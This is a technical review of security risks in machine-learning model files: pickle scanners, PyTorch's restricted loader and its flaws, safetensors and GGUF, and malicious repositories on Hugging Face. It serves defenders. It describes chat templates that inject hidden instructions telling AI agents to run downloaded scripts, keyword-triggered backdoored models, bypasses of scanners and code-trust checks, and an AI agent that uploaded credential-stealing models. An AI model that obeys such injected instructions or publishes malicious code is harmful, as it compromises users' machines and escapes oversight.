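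DITTO's results also depend on the language model. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models. The missed files were demonstrations that did things like print a message, so the disagreement is partly about whether a harmless demonstration should count as malicious. The researchers also read all 20 false alarms that DITTO raised with its default model over three runs. In seven, the model's explanation described normal loading but its verdict was "likely malicious". In the other 13, the record didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless.

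The researchers also tested DITTO against a prompt injection. They hid an attack among more than 800 harmless steps, with a note telling the model to ignore any warnings, and DITTO still detected it. They call the tests preliminary, and an attacker could make many more attempts than they did.

### SafePickle and the trouble with home-made benchmarks

A scanner can also ignore function names. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) counted how often each type of pickle instruction occurs in a file and trained standard machine-learning classifiers on the proportions. They used 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, which they labelled by converting each pickle into Python code and inspecting it. Their best classifier takes less than a millisecond per file. They report an F1 score of 90.01 percent on their own files, compared with 62.75 percent for Fickling, the best existing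 scanner they tried.

That comparison is not quite fair. SafePickle's 90.01 percent matches the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting malicious files and one for detecting harmless ones, while the existing scanners' figures match the F1 score for malicious files alone. SafePickle's published detection rates give an F1 score of about 82 percent for malicious files, which is still well ahead of the existing scanners.

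The trained classifier loses its lead over PickleScan on files from other sources. Ohayon and colleagues tested it on Kellas and colleagues' collection and reported an F1 of 81.22 percent, below PickleScan's 86.79. The classifier's reported score looks too high. It caught 93 percent of the malicious files but also flagged 39 percent of the harmless ones, and in a collection of 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, those rates give an F1 of about 59 percent. The classifier did better on two small sets of difficult files. It detected all nine samples that the researchers had rebuilt from a study of scanner evasion, and all five in a set of real malware, four of which came from the nullifAI case. PickleScan detected four of the five real malware files.

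Each team tested its tool on a benchmark it had built, and the choice of files and settings can matter more than the tool. Fickling passed 99 percent of harmless files in Trail of Bits' test, 86 percent in Ohayon and colleagues', 57 percent in Kellas and colleagues' and 0.5 percent on PickleBench. For PickleBench, Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default allowlist, which approves only a few of Python's built-in functions and none from the machine-learning libraries that most models need. ModelScan flagged 4.9 percent of harmless files on PickleBench and all of those in Ohayon and colleagues' test, although the two tests shared many of the same models. PickleBench also includes nine attack files that Qin and colleagues made to exploit weaknesses in the older scanners. DITTO's advantage is large enough that it probably isn't just a product of the benchmark, but its false-alarm rate of 0.7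 percent may differ on other files.

### Scanners that load the file

Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner that Casey and colleagues built for their 2024 survey, out of their comparison because they considered it unsafe to run on their own machine. By the time ModelTracer can report a malicious file, the file's payload has already run. The payload could therefore steal a monitor's keys even if the scanner correctly flags the file. Such a scanner has to run on an isolated, disposable system that holds nothing worth stealing.

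Loading a file in a sandbox can show whether it is harmful when its list of imports does not. Kellas and colleagues' collection included a copy of a Twitter sentiment model labelled as malicious. Qin and colleagues inspected it by hand, ran it in a sandbox, found that it did nothing harmful, and removed it from the list of malicious models.

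## PyTorch's restricted loader

A restricted loader checks each instruction in a file just before carrying it out, so it loads the same contents it checked. A scanner, by contrast, leaves the loading to another program, which may read the file differently. PyTorch has had a restricted loader since version 1.13, released in late 2022. Passing `weights_only=True` to `torch.load` turns it on, and it has been on by default since version 2.6.

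The option replaces Python's pickle machine with a smaller one that PyTorch's developers wrote. In PyTorch 2.6, the smaller machine's source code, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, covers 34 opcodes, and any other opcode stops the load with an error. The main difference is that Python's machine imports the functions a pickle names, while the restricted machine imports nothing. It looks each name up in a fixed table of approved functions and types, and raises an error if the name isn't there. The table contains PyTorch's tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights), the functions that rebuild them, and a few plain Python types such as sets and complex numbers. Before calling a function or restoring an object's contents, the machine checks the function or the object's type against the table again.

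The "hello" pickle described earlier would fail because it uses newer opcodes. PyTorch saves files in an older version of pickle, and the restricted machine in PyTorch 2.6 doesn't support newer opcodes such as STACK_GLOBAL. The file would still fail if it were rewritten with older opcodes, because `print` isn't in the table. The machine also lacks the opcodes that fetch a function by its registry number, which Qin and colleagues used to hide a function's name from scanners.

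Users can add names to the loader's allowlist, but the loader blocks anything a file tries to import from `os`, `sys` and two related modules, even if the user has approved it.

### A checkpoint it accepts and one it refuses

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the official guide to saving and loading, recommends saving a model as a state dict, a dictionary that names each array of numbers. The guide gives the example of a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers passing through a network. The layer's state dict has five entries: weights, biases, a running mean, a running variance and a counter.

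To load this file, the restricted machine looks up `OrderedDict`, a standard Python dictionary type, in the table and creates an empty one. For each of the five entries, it looks up one of PyTorch's rebuilding functions, calls it to attach the stored numbers to an array, and puts the array into the dictionary under the entry's name. Everything it looks up is in the table, so the load succeeds. The user then creates a new layer from PyTorch's own code and copies the numbers into it, so none of the code that the layer runs comes from the file.

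To show a refusal, the guide defines `MyTensor`, a type that differs from an ordinary tensor only in name, and saves a two-by-three array of random numbers as a `MyTensor`. `torch.load` stops with an error because `MyTensor` isn't in the table. The file is harmless, but `torch.load` checks only the name, so a file that named `eval` would produce the same error.

The user can now approve `MyTensor`, either until the approval is withdrawn or for a single block of code, and load the file again. Alternatively, they can pass `weights_only=False`, which loads the file with Python's full pickle machine. The error message describes both options and includes a warning to use either only if the user trusts the source of the checkpoint.

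Users should read a function's code before approving it, because an approved function can be called with any arguments the file's author chooses. PyTorch can list the unapproved functions and types in a checkpoint without loading it, but the list may be incomplete because some types are created only during loading. A user who approves everything on the list can still get an error when loading a file that contains data from NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical arrays.

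Users can turn the protection off with one argument, `weights_only=False`. PyTorch's guide recommends this for checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of a state dict, as older ones often do.

A library can also turn the protection off without the user noticing. Kellas and colleagues found that Flair, the language-processing library, does this in its loading function because its models use names outside the table. Loading a Flair model in the documented way therefore runs the full pickle machine, even on versions of PyTorch that default to the restricted one. A monitor can prevent this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which imposes the restricted machine on every call to `torch.load`, including calls that explicitly turn it off, but Flair models will then fail to load.

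### How it became the default

PyTorch's developers began warning users of the change in version 2.4. Their forum post *BC-Breaking Change* (mikaylagawarecki) announced that the new default had reached the nightly builds (daily test versions) and would apply from version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues date the new default to November 2024, which fits the nightly builds better than the stable release of 2.6 in January 2025.

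As an example of the danger, the announcement cites an incident in which an intern at ByteDance attacked the company's training cluster, partly by inserting code into model checkpoints. The new default is expected to improve safety "incrementally", according to the announcement. Under this default, a program that passes its own pickle module to `torch.load` still gets unrestricted loading unless it requests the restricted kind.

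### CVE-2025-32434

Before version 2.6, careful users turned the option on themselves, and PyTorch's documentation described this as safe. On 18 April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) reported that a malicious file could run commands on their machines even with the option on. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, had found the flaw, which affected every version up to 2.5.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

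The cause was outside the restricted machine. `torch.load` uses a different routine for each kind of file it opens. Zhou and Song (2025) explained in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference, that it still accepted TorchScript archives when the option was on. They found several vulnerabilities in the TorchScript code and used them to run commands. Alexander Lent instead attributed the problem to PyTorch's old TAR format. In a comment on *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (Hanwate, 2025), a bug report for the Fedora operating system, he wrote that TAR files still loaded unsafely with the option on.

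Both accounts are consistent with the repaired code. In version 2.6, PyTorch raises an error for TorchScript archives and TAR files whenever the option is on. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 used the TAR layout, so loading it in version 2.6 with default settings would have raised an error instead of opening a reverse shell.

The fixed version had been out for about three months when the advisory appeared, so only people who hadn't upgraded were still at risk. Some couldn't upgrade. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user who had to stay on version 2.1.2 described getting a series of errors after copying ten sets of changes from 2.6 into the older code. The reply was that a fix for such an old version probably didn't make sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models, which people generally shouldn't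 do. This advice is reasonable for most users but not for a monitor, which has to open untrusted models.

### Later flaws

The next flaw was in the restricted machine itself. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), published on 27 January 2026, again credits Ji'an Zhou. The machine did not properly check that instructions for filling a dictionary were acting on a dictionary, or that an array's declared size matched its stored data. A malicious checkpoint could exploit this to corrupt memory and potentially run code. MITRE's record of the flaw, CVE-2026-24747 (2026), rates its severity at 8.8. In an assessment included in the record, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, reported no known exploitation three days after publication.

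PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. A monitor that upgraded to 2.6 because of the 2025 flaw and has not upgraded since is still exposed to this one. The Debian operating system's packages of PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 are also vulnerable, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*.

The memory corruption came from bugs in how the machine handled permitted instructions and data, so approving fewer names would not have prevented it. PyTorch's guide for version 2.13, last updated in May 2026, warns that more such bugs may exist and that the option doesn't protect against files made to crash or stall the program. A file can also load without error and do damage later, for instance by supplying out-of-range array positions that the user's own code then reads or writes.

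In July 2026, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, reported an attack that got past the restricted loader at its default settings.

### PickleBall

PyTorch's table is the same for every model, so it leaves out names that only one library needs. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loader that gives each library its own list. It assumes that the library is trustworthy and the model file is malicious, and uses the library's source code to work out what a legitimate file would contain.

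PickleBall's analysis starts from the class of object that the library's loading function is supposed to return. Suppose this is a class called `Model` with one `Tensor` attribute, `weights`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall allows files to import it and moves on to the types of its attributes. `Tensor` does have a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function for reading weights from disk, so PickleBall allows files to import and call that function. The function's only argument is a file name, so there are no more classes to analyze and the analysis ends. The resulting policy allows two imports and one call. A file that imports `os.system` violates the policy because `os.system` is not one of the allowed imports, so it does not need to be on a denylist.

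Real policies are much longer. The Flair models the researchers tested used 34 names and called six of them, while the policy for Flair allows 1,186 names and 62 calls. Python programs often don't declare the type of an attribute, so the analysis includes many names that no model needs. An attacker might be able to combine some of the permitted calls into something harmful. The researchers knew of no such attack but didn't rule one out.

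The analysis can also miss names that legitimate files need, usually because a program added something to the model after creating it. PickleBall therefore replaces each unapproved import with a dummy object and raises an error only if something uses the dummy. Twelve Flair models loaded this way because the names missing from their policy belonged to leftover training records, which the models didn't need in order to run.

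Producing a policy took between 9 and 30 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library changes. Loading a model took a median of 1.75 percent longer than with ordinary pickle, but that comparison used the version of pickle written in Python, and most users have the faster one written in C. Before producing policies for five of the 16 libraries tested, the researchers edited between about 10 and 100 lines of source code by hand because their analysis software couldn't handle some features of Python.

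The test set contained 252 harmless models, chosen from those with at least 100 downloads a month, and 84 malicious files. Earlier scans of Hugging Face had found 82 of the malicious files, and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. For PickleBall, a harmless model counted as loaded only if it also produced the same output as with ordinary pickle.

| Tool | Malicious files stopped or flagged, out of 84 | Harmless models loaded or passed, out of 252 |
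|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 | 252 |
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 | 236 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

At least one of the 84 files counted as malicious was probably harmless. It was a Twitter sentiment model that Qin and colleagues later cleared, but refusing it counted as a success for a loader. Attackers and researchers had also made most of the malicious files before PickleBall existed, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies its policies first.

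PyTorch's loader opened every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four (Flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two generations of the image-recognition library YOLO). PickleBall opened 46 of the 95 models from those four. It failed on two models from the speech library MeloTTS that PyTorch's loader had opened, because they loaded a second pickle while running and PickleBall blocked a call in it. The test of PyTorch's loader ended once the model had loaded, so it never reached the second pickle.

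Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall failed to load, 36 were from the newer YOLO library, YOLOv11, and eight were from the older YOLOv5. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming. For instance, the policy might allow a component under the name `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the model file uses the name `models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues instead point to the YOLO models' reliance on custom functions and on potentially harmful ones such as `getattr`. Programmers could fix the naming problem by making PickleBall treat both names as the same component, but they could not safely put `getattr` on an allowlist, because attackers use it too.

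### The cost of refusing harmless models

PyTorch's loader refused 38 percent of the harmless models in that test, but 51 of the 252 came from YOLOv11, so the figure depends heavily on the researchers' choice of libraries. A broader survey by Kellas and colleagues found a lower rate. They examined 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them, or 15.4 percent, at least one model used a name that PyTorch's loader doesn't approve. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Together they used only 36 unapproved names, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. Approving more names might therefore let many of these models load, but attackers could use each added name too.

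Most refusals are therefore false alarms. If about one upload in 2,100 is malicious, as in Ali and Case's survey, and the loader refuses 15 percent of harmless ones, a user would see roughly 300 harmless refusals for every malicious file. The two figures come from different groups of models, so the true ratio could be quite different, but it would have to be far lower for most refusals to involve malicious files. People who have turned the protection off many times without harm will probably do it again for the malicious file, and the loader then won't protect them, however well it performed in the test.

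It is much worse for a scanner to miss a malicious file than for a loader to refuse a harmless one, because the missed file can give an attacker control of the machine that loads it. A refusal takes up somebody's time, but for a monitor the delay is often small. The company in the opening example can require its AI agent to submit a state dict, which PyTorch's loader accepts, and send back anything else. The agent then does the extra work, and the monitor never has to decide whether an unfamiliar function is safe.

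A monitor that checks models from strangers can't depend on them to save their files again. It could use PickleBall to load some of the models that PyTorch refuses, but PickleBall requires the expected object type before it opens a file, so the monitor would have to identify the library each model came from. If the only evidence is the uploader's description, a malicious uploader can choose which PickleBall policy applies. This made no difference in the researchers' test, because each of the 16 policies blocked every malicious file. If neither loader accepts a model, the monitor can report that it couldn't check the model, or load it with the full pickle machine on an isolated computer.

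## Safetensors, GGUF and the configuration files beside them

A monitor doesn't have to choose between refusing a checkpoint and running its pickle if the checkpoint's format cannot express a function call. Hugging Face released such a format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains a model's tensors, a short description of each and optional plain-text notes. The network's design has to come from elsewhere, usually a framework's own code and a configuration file beside the weights.

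### The safetensors layout

According to the safetensors library's documentation on Docs.rs, a site for Rust programming language documentation, a safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes are a whole number that gives the length of the header. The header, which comes next, is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and two offsets marking where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is the byte buffer, which contains the tensors' raw numbers.

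Suppose a file has one tensor, "w", a 2×2 grid of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its header could be:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This has 57 characters of one byte each. The format allows spaces at the end of the header, and a program writing the file might add seven to reach 64 bytes, a multiple of eight. The whole file is then 88 bytes long.

| Bytes, counting from 0 | Contents |
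|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 64, the length of the header |
| 8 to 71 | The header: 57 characters and seven spaces |
| 72 to 87 | Four numbers of four bytes each |

The offsets count from the start of the buffer, not the start of the file, and the second one is the position just after the tensor's last byte. A 2×2 tensor of four-byte (32-bit) numbers needs 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes, which matches the offsets' span of 16 − 0 = 16. The buffer runs from byte 72 to the end of the 88-byte file, so it holds 88 − 72 = 16 bytes and the tensor fills it exactly. To load the tensor, the library only has to attach those bytes to an array of the right shape.

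### What the parser has to check

An attacker can write any shape and offsets into the header, so the parser can't rely on them. The library's source code on Docs.rs defines errors for impossible sizes and for data that no tensor uses. An older version of the documentation there has rules for names and notes.

| Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The header is at most 100 MB long and starts with an opening brace | A huge header could stall the parser, or filler at the start could help the file pass as another format |
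| A tensor's offsets span exactly the bytes that its shape and type require | The program could read past the tensor into neighbouring memory |
| The size calculation stays within the largest number the machine can hold | The result could wrap round to a small number and pass the size check |
| The tensors cover the whole buffer, up to the last byte of the file | Somebody could hide other data in a gap or at the end |
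| No two tensors share a name | Two programs could load different tensors from the same file |
| Notes consist only of text | Programs could interpret nested data in different ways |

The rule on size calculations matters because computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. If a header gives a tensor's shape as 2³² × 2³², the product is 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest number that fits in 64 bits, so an unchecked multiplication gives 0. A parser that used this result would accept the tensor with no data, and any later code that relied on the shape would read far outside the file's contents.

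The rule against repeated names is less dependable. The documentation warns that some parsers may not enforce it, and two parsers that accept repeated names could read the same header differently, like the scanner and loader in the earlier "setup" example. A monitor can check the header for repeated names before it loads the file.

### The 2023 audit

In 2023, the research group EleutherAI, the image-model company Stability AI and Hugging Face arranged an outside review of the safetensors library. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) describes the work. Two consultants spent five days in March reading the source code and documentation and running tests.

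EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The audit did find some imprecise wording in the specification and some missing checks that allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. A polyglot could cause a parser mismatch, for instance if a scanner treated it as a picture and a loader treated it as a model. The developers fixed both problems and added tests.

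The audit is good evidence about the library as it was in March 2023, but it took only two person-weeks, and the code has changed since. For example, the library now supports numbers smaller than one byte, which need their own checks. The audit also covered only Hugging Face's library. Anyone can write another safetensors parser, and nothing in the format guarantees that it will include the checks.

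### Who uses safetensors

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than the safetensors format and still active in 2024. Their owners made 4,889 updates to model files, and 418 of these added a safetensors file. In 95.7 percent of the 418, the owners had accepted a copy from Hugging Face's conversion tool, which turns a PyTorch checkpoint into a safetensors file and proposes adding it to the repository.

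Across the 35,094 repositories where people had used the tool, owners had accepted only 13.9 percent of its proposals, and 83.5 percent were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024. The main sample excluded every repository created after safetensors came out, so it doesn't measure how common the format is among new models, where pickle has become much rarer.

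To learn why owners hesitated, the study also looked at the 27 proposals with at least two comments from people. A frequent concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some owners had received files that would not load, and others reported worse results than with the original. One developer valued safetensors mainly because it loads faster, not because it is safer.

These complaints are anecdotal, and the researchers did not test the converted models. The complaints still matter to a monitor that converts a checkpoint to open it safely, because the monitor then tests the converted copy rather than the original. Comparing the two copies' outputs would require loading the original pickle, which the conversion was meant to avoid.

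Adding a safetensors file to a repository doesn't remove the old PyTorch pickle file. Casey and colleagues found that 394 repositories, 98.7 percent of those that had converted to safetensors, kept their PyTorch files. The two files can hold different weights, so a monitor that examines only the safetensors file doesn't protect a user whose program loads the PyTorch file.

### GGUF and its chat template

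People who run language models on their own computers mostly use GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp. According to Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantized models (models with their numbers rounded to save memory) in January 2026, about 88 percent of them in GGUF.

A safetensors repository usually needs several JSON files beside the weights, while GGUF puts roughly the same contents in one file, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains. According to Düzgün, a GGUF file starts with a header and a table of metadata, followed by a table of tensors, padding, and the weights.

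The metadata includes a chat template, a small program that adds markers to a conversation to show where each turn begins. A language model needs these markers because it reads the conversation as one continuous text, and each family of models uses different ones. The template is written in Jinja, a language for generating text, and can contain conditions and loops.

GGUF therefore isn't purely a data format. llama.cpp and similar programs run the template in a restricted engine that has no access to Python or the operating system, so a template can only change the text the model reads. It can't open a reverse shell as a pickle can. Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template, normally in a separate file.

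### Memory bugs in GGUF parsers

GGUF's tables contain many sizes and positions, and the parser has to calculate with them correctly. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes an integer overflow (the wrap-round error from the 2³² example) in the part of llama.cpp that reads GGUF files. A file could make the program read or write outside the memory the program had set aside. The entry rates the severity at 8.9 out of 10, and the developers have fixed the flaw.

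A second entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), describes how a file could trigger a failed assertion in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if something the programmers expected to be true is false. The entry's severity score of 7.5 counts this as a leak of confidential data, which is odd, because a failed assertion normally just ends the program. A monitor that stopped this way would return no verdict.

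The llama.cpp project also has a separate GGUF parser in Python. In the forum thread *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a file on Hugging Face as suspicious. A reply said the file was a 44-byte security test showing that the Python parser lacked the limits on text and list length that the C++ parser enforced. A forum reply is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible. A monitor's own scripts may well use the Python parser, so they could fail on a file that the C++ program rejects cleanly.

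These flaws come from arithmetic errors and missing limits, so a file can trigger them without containing a function call. A safetensors parser without its own checks would have the same problems.

### The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

The five malicious models that Düzgün found did not exploit any parser bug. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his scan on 26 November included 226,310 GGUF repositories. Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had published the five models and advertised them as "uncensored".

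Mir2k's two models had a Windows program after the last tensor. The program, called ollie, lets an attacker control the computer remotely, steals passwords saved in browsers, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle. GGUF loaders read only the parts that the file's tables point to, so the extra data didn't affect the models' answers or cause a warning. A safetensors file can't carry such an attachment, because the library rejects any file with bytes left over.

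At first, nothing in the models would have led anyone to run the hidden program. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both chat templates with versions that included an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. A user who ran the command would extract ollie from the model file and start it.

The three timdedid models were identical and contained no hidden program. When the user's message included a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to the conversation, directing any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The added text did not appear in the chat window. Düzgün could not recover the later stage of this attack.

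ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that loading the models infected nobody. The Mir2k attack needed a person to run the command, and the timdedid attack needed an agent with permission to run one. Both are closer to prompt injection than to the pickle attacks, because they depend on how a person or a model responds to text. A monitor that gives a command line to the model it is testing would meet the condition for the timdedid attack.

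Reports disagree on when Mir2k uploaded the two models. Faisal gives 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a repost of a Japanese news story, gives 14 and 16 November. The later dates are more likely, because ThreatRoundup's detailed summary of Düzgün's report says the account created its repositories on 22 November.

The download totals differ because people counted on different days. The five models had 2,428 downloads on 27 November. Faisal and 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, both give a total of 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed the models. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but he explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Copies from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that prompts the user to run it.

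Antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the files. Comparing each file's length with the end of its last tensor, as given in the tensor table, would have exposed the hidden program from the first upload. A monitor can make this check and treat any data past that point, beyond a little padding, as suspicious. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this without running the model and can write a clean copy with the same weights.

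The comparison can't find everything hidden in a model. *EvilModel* (2021), which Düzgün cites, stored malware in the least significant digits of the weights. Any numbers are valid weights, so a safetensors parser would accept such a file. The malware does nothing until another program extracts it.

The template needs a separate check. Its text is readable, and Pillar Security argues that anyone who reads it can spot added instructions. However, few people treat templates as code that needs a security review. Testing the model's behaviour is less reliable, because a monitor that supplies its own template never runs the malicious one, and a monitor that uses the template that came with the model may never send the phrase that triggers it. Fogel and colleagues showed in 2026, across 18 models and four programs for running them, that a malicious template can stay dormant until such a phrase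 appears.

### Code that comes with the weights

A repository can hold harmless weights and malicious Python. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face under a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy had an almost identical description and an extra file, `loader.py`, which downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows. The repository was trending and had over 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it. Only people who ran the supplied scripts were at risk, so there were probably far fewer infections than downloads.

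Libraries can also run Python code from a model's repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, uses `config.json` to choose the network's design. If the library doesn't include that design, an entry called `auto_map` can point to Python files in the repository. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The setting doesn't inspect the code, which can then do anything the user can do.

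Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, has the same setting. On 27 July 2026 the security company Zafran published several ways for a repository to run its own Python even when the user had left the setting off. The Hacker News reports that Zafran traced them all to one design decision. When loading a model with custom code, Diffusers made two requests to Hugging Face. The first fetched the configuration file, after which Diffusers checked for custom code. The second fetched the repository, after which Diffusers loaded the code. An attacker only had to get Diffusers to load code that the check had not examined.

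The flaws have three CVE numbers, and Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains how they worked:

- In CVE-2026-44827, a user who asked for no custom code left a setting empty. The loader turned the empty value into a file name and ran a file with that name if the repository had one. The check used a different routine and ignored the file.
- In CVE-2026-45804, the attacker changed the configuration between the two requests. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first download, but with a popular repository some users would fall into the gap by chance.
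- CVE-2026-44513 covers three further variants. In one, Diffusers skipped the check entirely when it loaded a repository already saved on the user's disk.

The last variant is the most relevant to a monitor, because it is otherwise sensible to download a repository, scan it and then load the saved copy. The maintainers advised users who couldn't upgrade to search saved copies for unexpected Python files before loading them.

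Hugging Face released the fix in Diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May, about six weeks after Zafran reported the first two flaws. The library now runs the check when it loads the code. PyTorch's restricted loader follows the same principle.

*Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a milder flaw of this kind in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. A repository can supply its own Python code for generating text, and the library saved this code to disk before asking whether the user trusted it. If the user refused, Transformers did not run the code but left the file in its cache, the folder where it keeps downloads. CERT/CC warns that a later load of a trusted model might run the leftover file, but gives no example.

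No patch existed when CERT/CC published the notice on 1 September, and Hugging Face had not sent a statement. A monitor can avoid the problem by using a new, empty cache for each repository and deleting it afterwards. This also prevents one uploader's files from affecting the next uploader's check.

### The AI agent's repositories

The fake Llama model that the ARTEX agent uploaded in November 2026 had several ways to run the same credential-stealing code. ThreatRoundup summarises the technical findings of JFrog's original report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. Besides the two pickle files, the repository had a `config.json` that directed Transformers to malicious Python files, so the code would run before the library read any weights. It also had a chat template meant to escape from the template engine and reach Python, unlike the templates in the GGUF case.

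Current default settings block all of these. PyTorch 2.6 and later don't load the pickles. Transformers doesn't run the Python files unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and it processes templates in a sandbox. Some servers that run models for other programs process templates with ordinary Jinja without a sandbox, so they would have been exposed.

The code collected passwords and keys from the machine's settings, including the token that identifies a program to Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of servers. It uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Machines that load models often have permission to contact Hugging Face, so blocking unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped the theft. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such machines download from the site but not upload to it.

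Five hours after the first upload, the same account published a second model, mistral-7b-utterance. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code looked for storage folders and database settings that appeared to belong to one particular system for serving models.

In the opening example, the company can avoid most of these risks by accepting only a safetensors file from its agent, writing the network's definition and any template itself, and ignoring everything else the agent supplied. This is enough if the company only wants to know how the weights behave. If other people are going to download the agent's whole repository, the monitor also has to read its Python files, configuration and template, and state exactly which revision its verdict covers. The templates in Mir2k's models were harmless before 26 November, so a reviewer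 could have approved them then, and users who later downloaded the latest version would still have received the malicious replacements.

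## Uploaded files that attacked Hugging Face's own services

A model hub can't refuse files as freely as a company that hires an agent can, because anyone can upload to the hub and its own servers open many of the files. Hugging Face converts models from one format to another, runs them so that visitors can try them, and reads datasets to show their first few rows. In early 2024, two security companies demonstrated that a single uploaded model could take over one of these services. In July 2026, AI agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and from there got into its internal clusters.

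### The converter that loaded pickles

On 21 February 2024 HiddenLayer published *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, which describes an attack on Hugging Face's safetensors conversion tool. A user typed in the name of a repository, and an official account called SFconvertbot proposed adding the converted file to it. Anyone could request this for any public repository, including other people's.

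The tool read the old file by calling `torch.load` with no restrictions, so it ran any code in the pickle. Conversion made the model safer for later users but put the machine doing the conversion at risk.

HiddenLayer's researchers added a harmless call to a copy of AlexNet, an old image-recognition model, and ran the model through a converter on their own computer. The call ran, but the conversion failed because the added code made the sizes of the old and new files differ by more than 1 percent, the converter's limit. The model's code ran before the size check and inside the same program, so the researchers had it replace the check with a function that never stopped the conversion. The altered model then passed through Hugging Face's live service.

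The live converter kept SFconvertbot's access token in an environment variable and could contact the internet. The researchers confirmed this by having their model send a request to an outside address, but they did not take the token. An attacker who took it could have proposed changes to any repository on the site under an official name. Owners would have had trouble spotting a bad proposal, because nobody can compare two sets of weights by eye.

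HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions from the bot and described its proposals as widely accepted, with Microsoft and Google accepting some. But Casey, Damian and colleagues later found that owners accepted only a small share of the proposals, so the number of repositories at risk was probably much smaller than the number of contributions.

HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker could leave code in the running converter to tamper with every model converted afterwards. The evidence for this was weaker because it came only from an imitation of the service that the researchers had built. They changed one of its functions from inside, and the change was still there after they reloaded the page.

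HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, so that Hugging Face could shut the converter down or add safeguards. HiddenLayer does not describe a fix. PyTorch's restricted loader existed at the time and would have refused this model, because the model called functions that are not in the loader's table of allowed functions.

### The service that ran uploaded models

The cloud security company Wiz attacked a different service, the Inference API, which loads a model on Hugging Face's servers so that visitors can send it text and see its answers. The Hacker News' *AI-as-a-Service Providers* (2024) reported the findings that April. Hugging Face's own scanner warned visitors about models it had marked as dangerous, but the service still loaded those models' pickles because many users depended on the format.

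Wiz added a reverse shell to a copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and uploaded the result as a private model. The shell opened when the researchers asked the model a question. They then made a version that ran a command when a question contained a certain keyword but answered ordinary questions normally, so testing it with ordinary prompts would not have revealed the attack.

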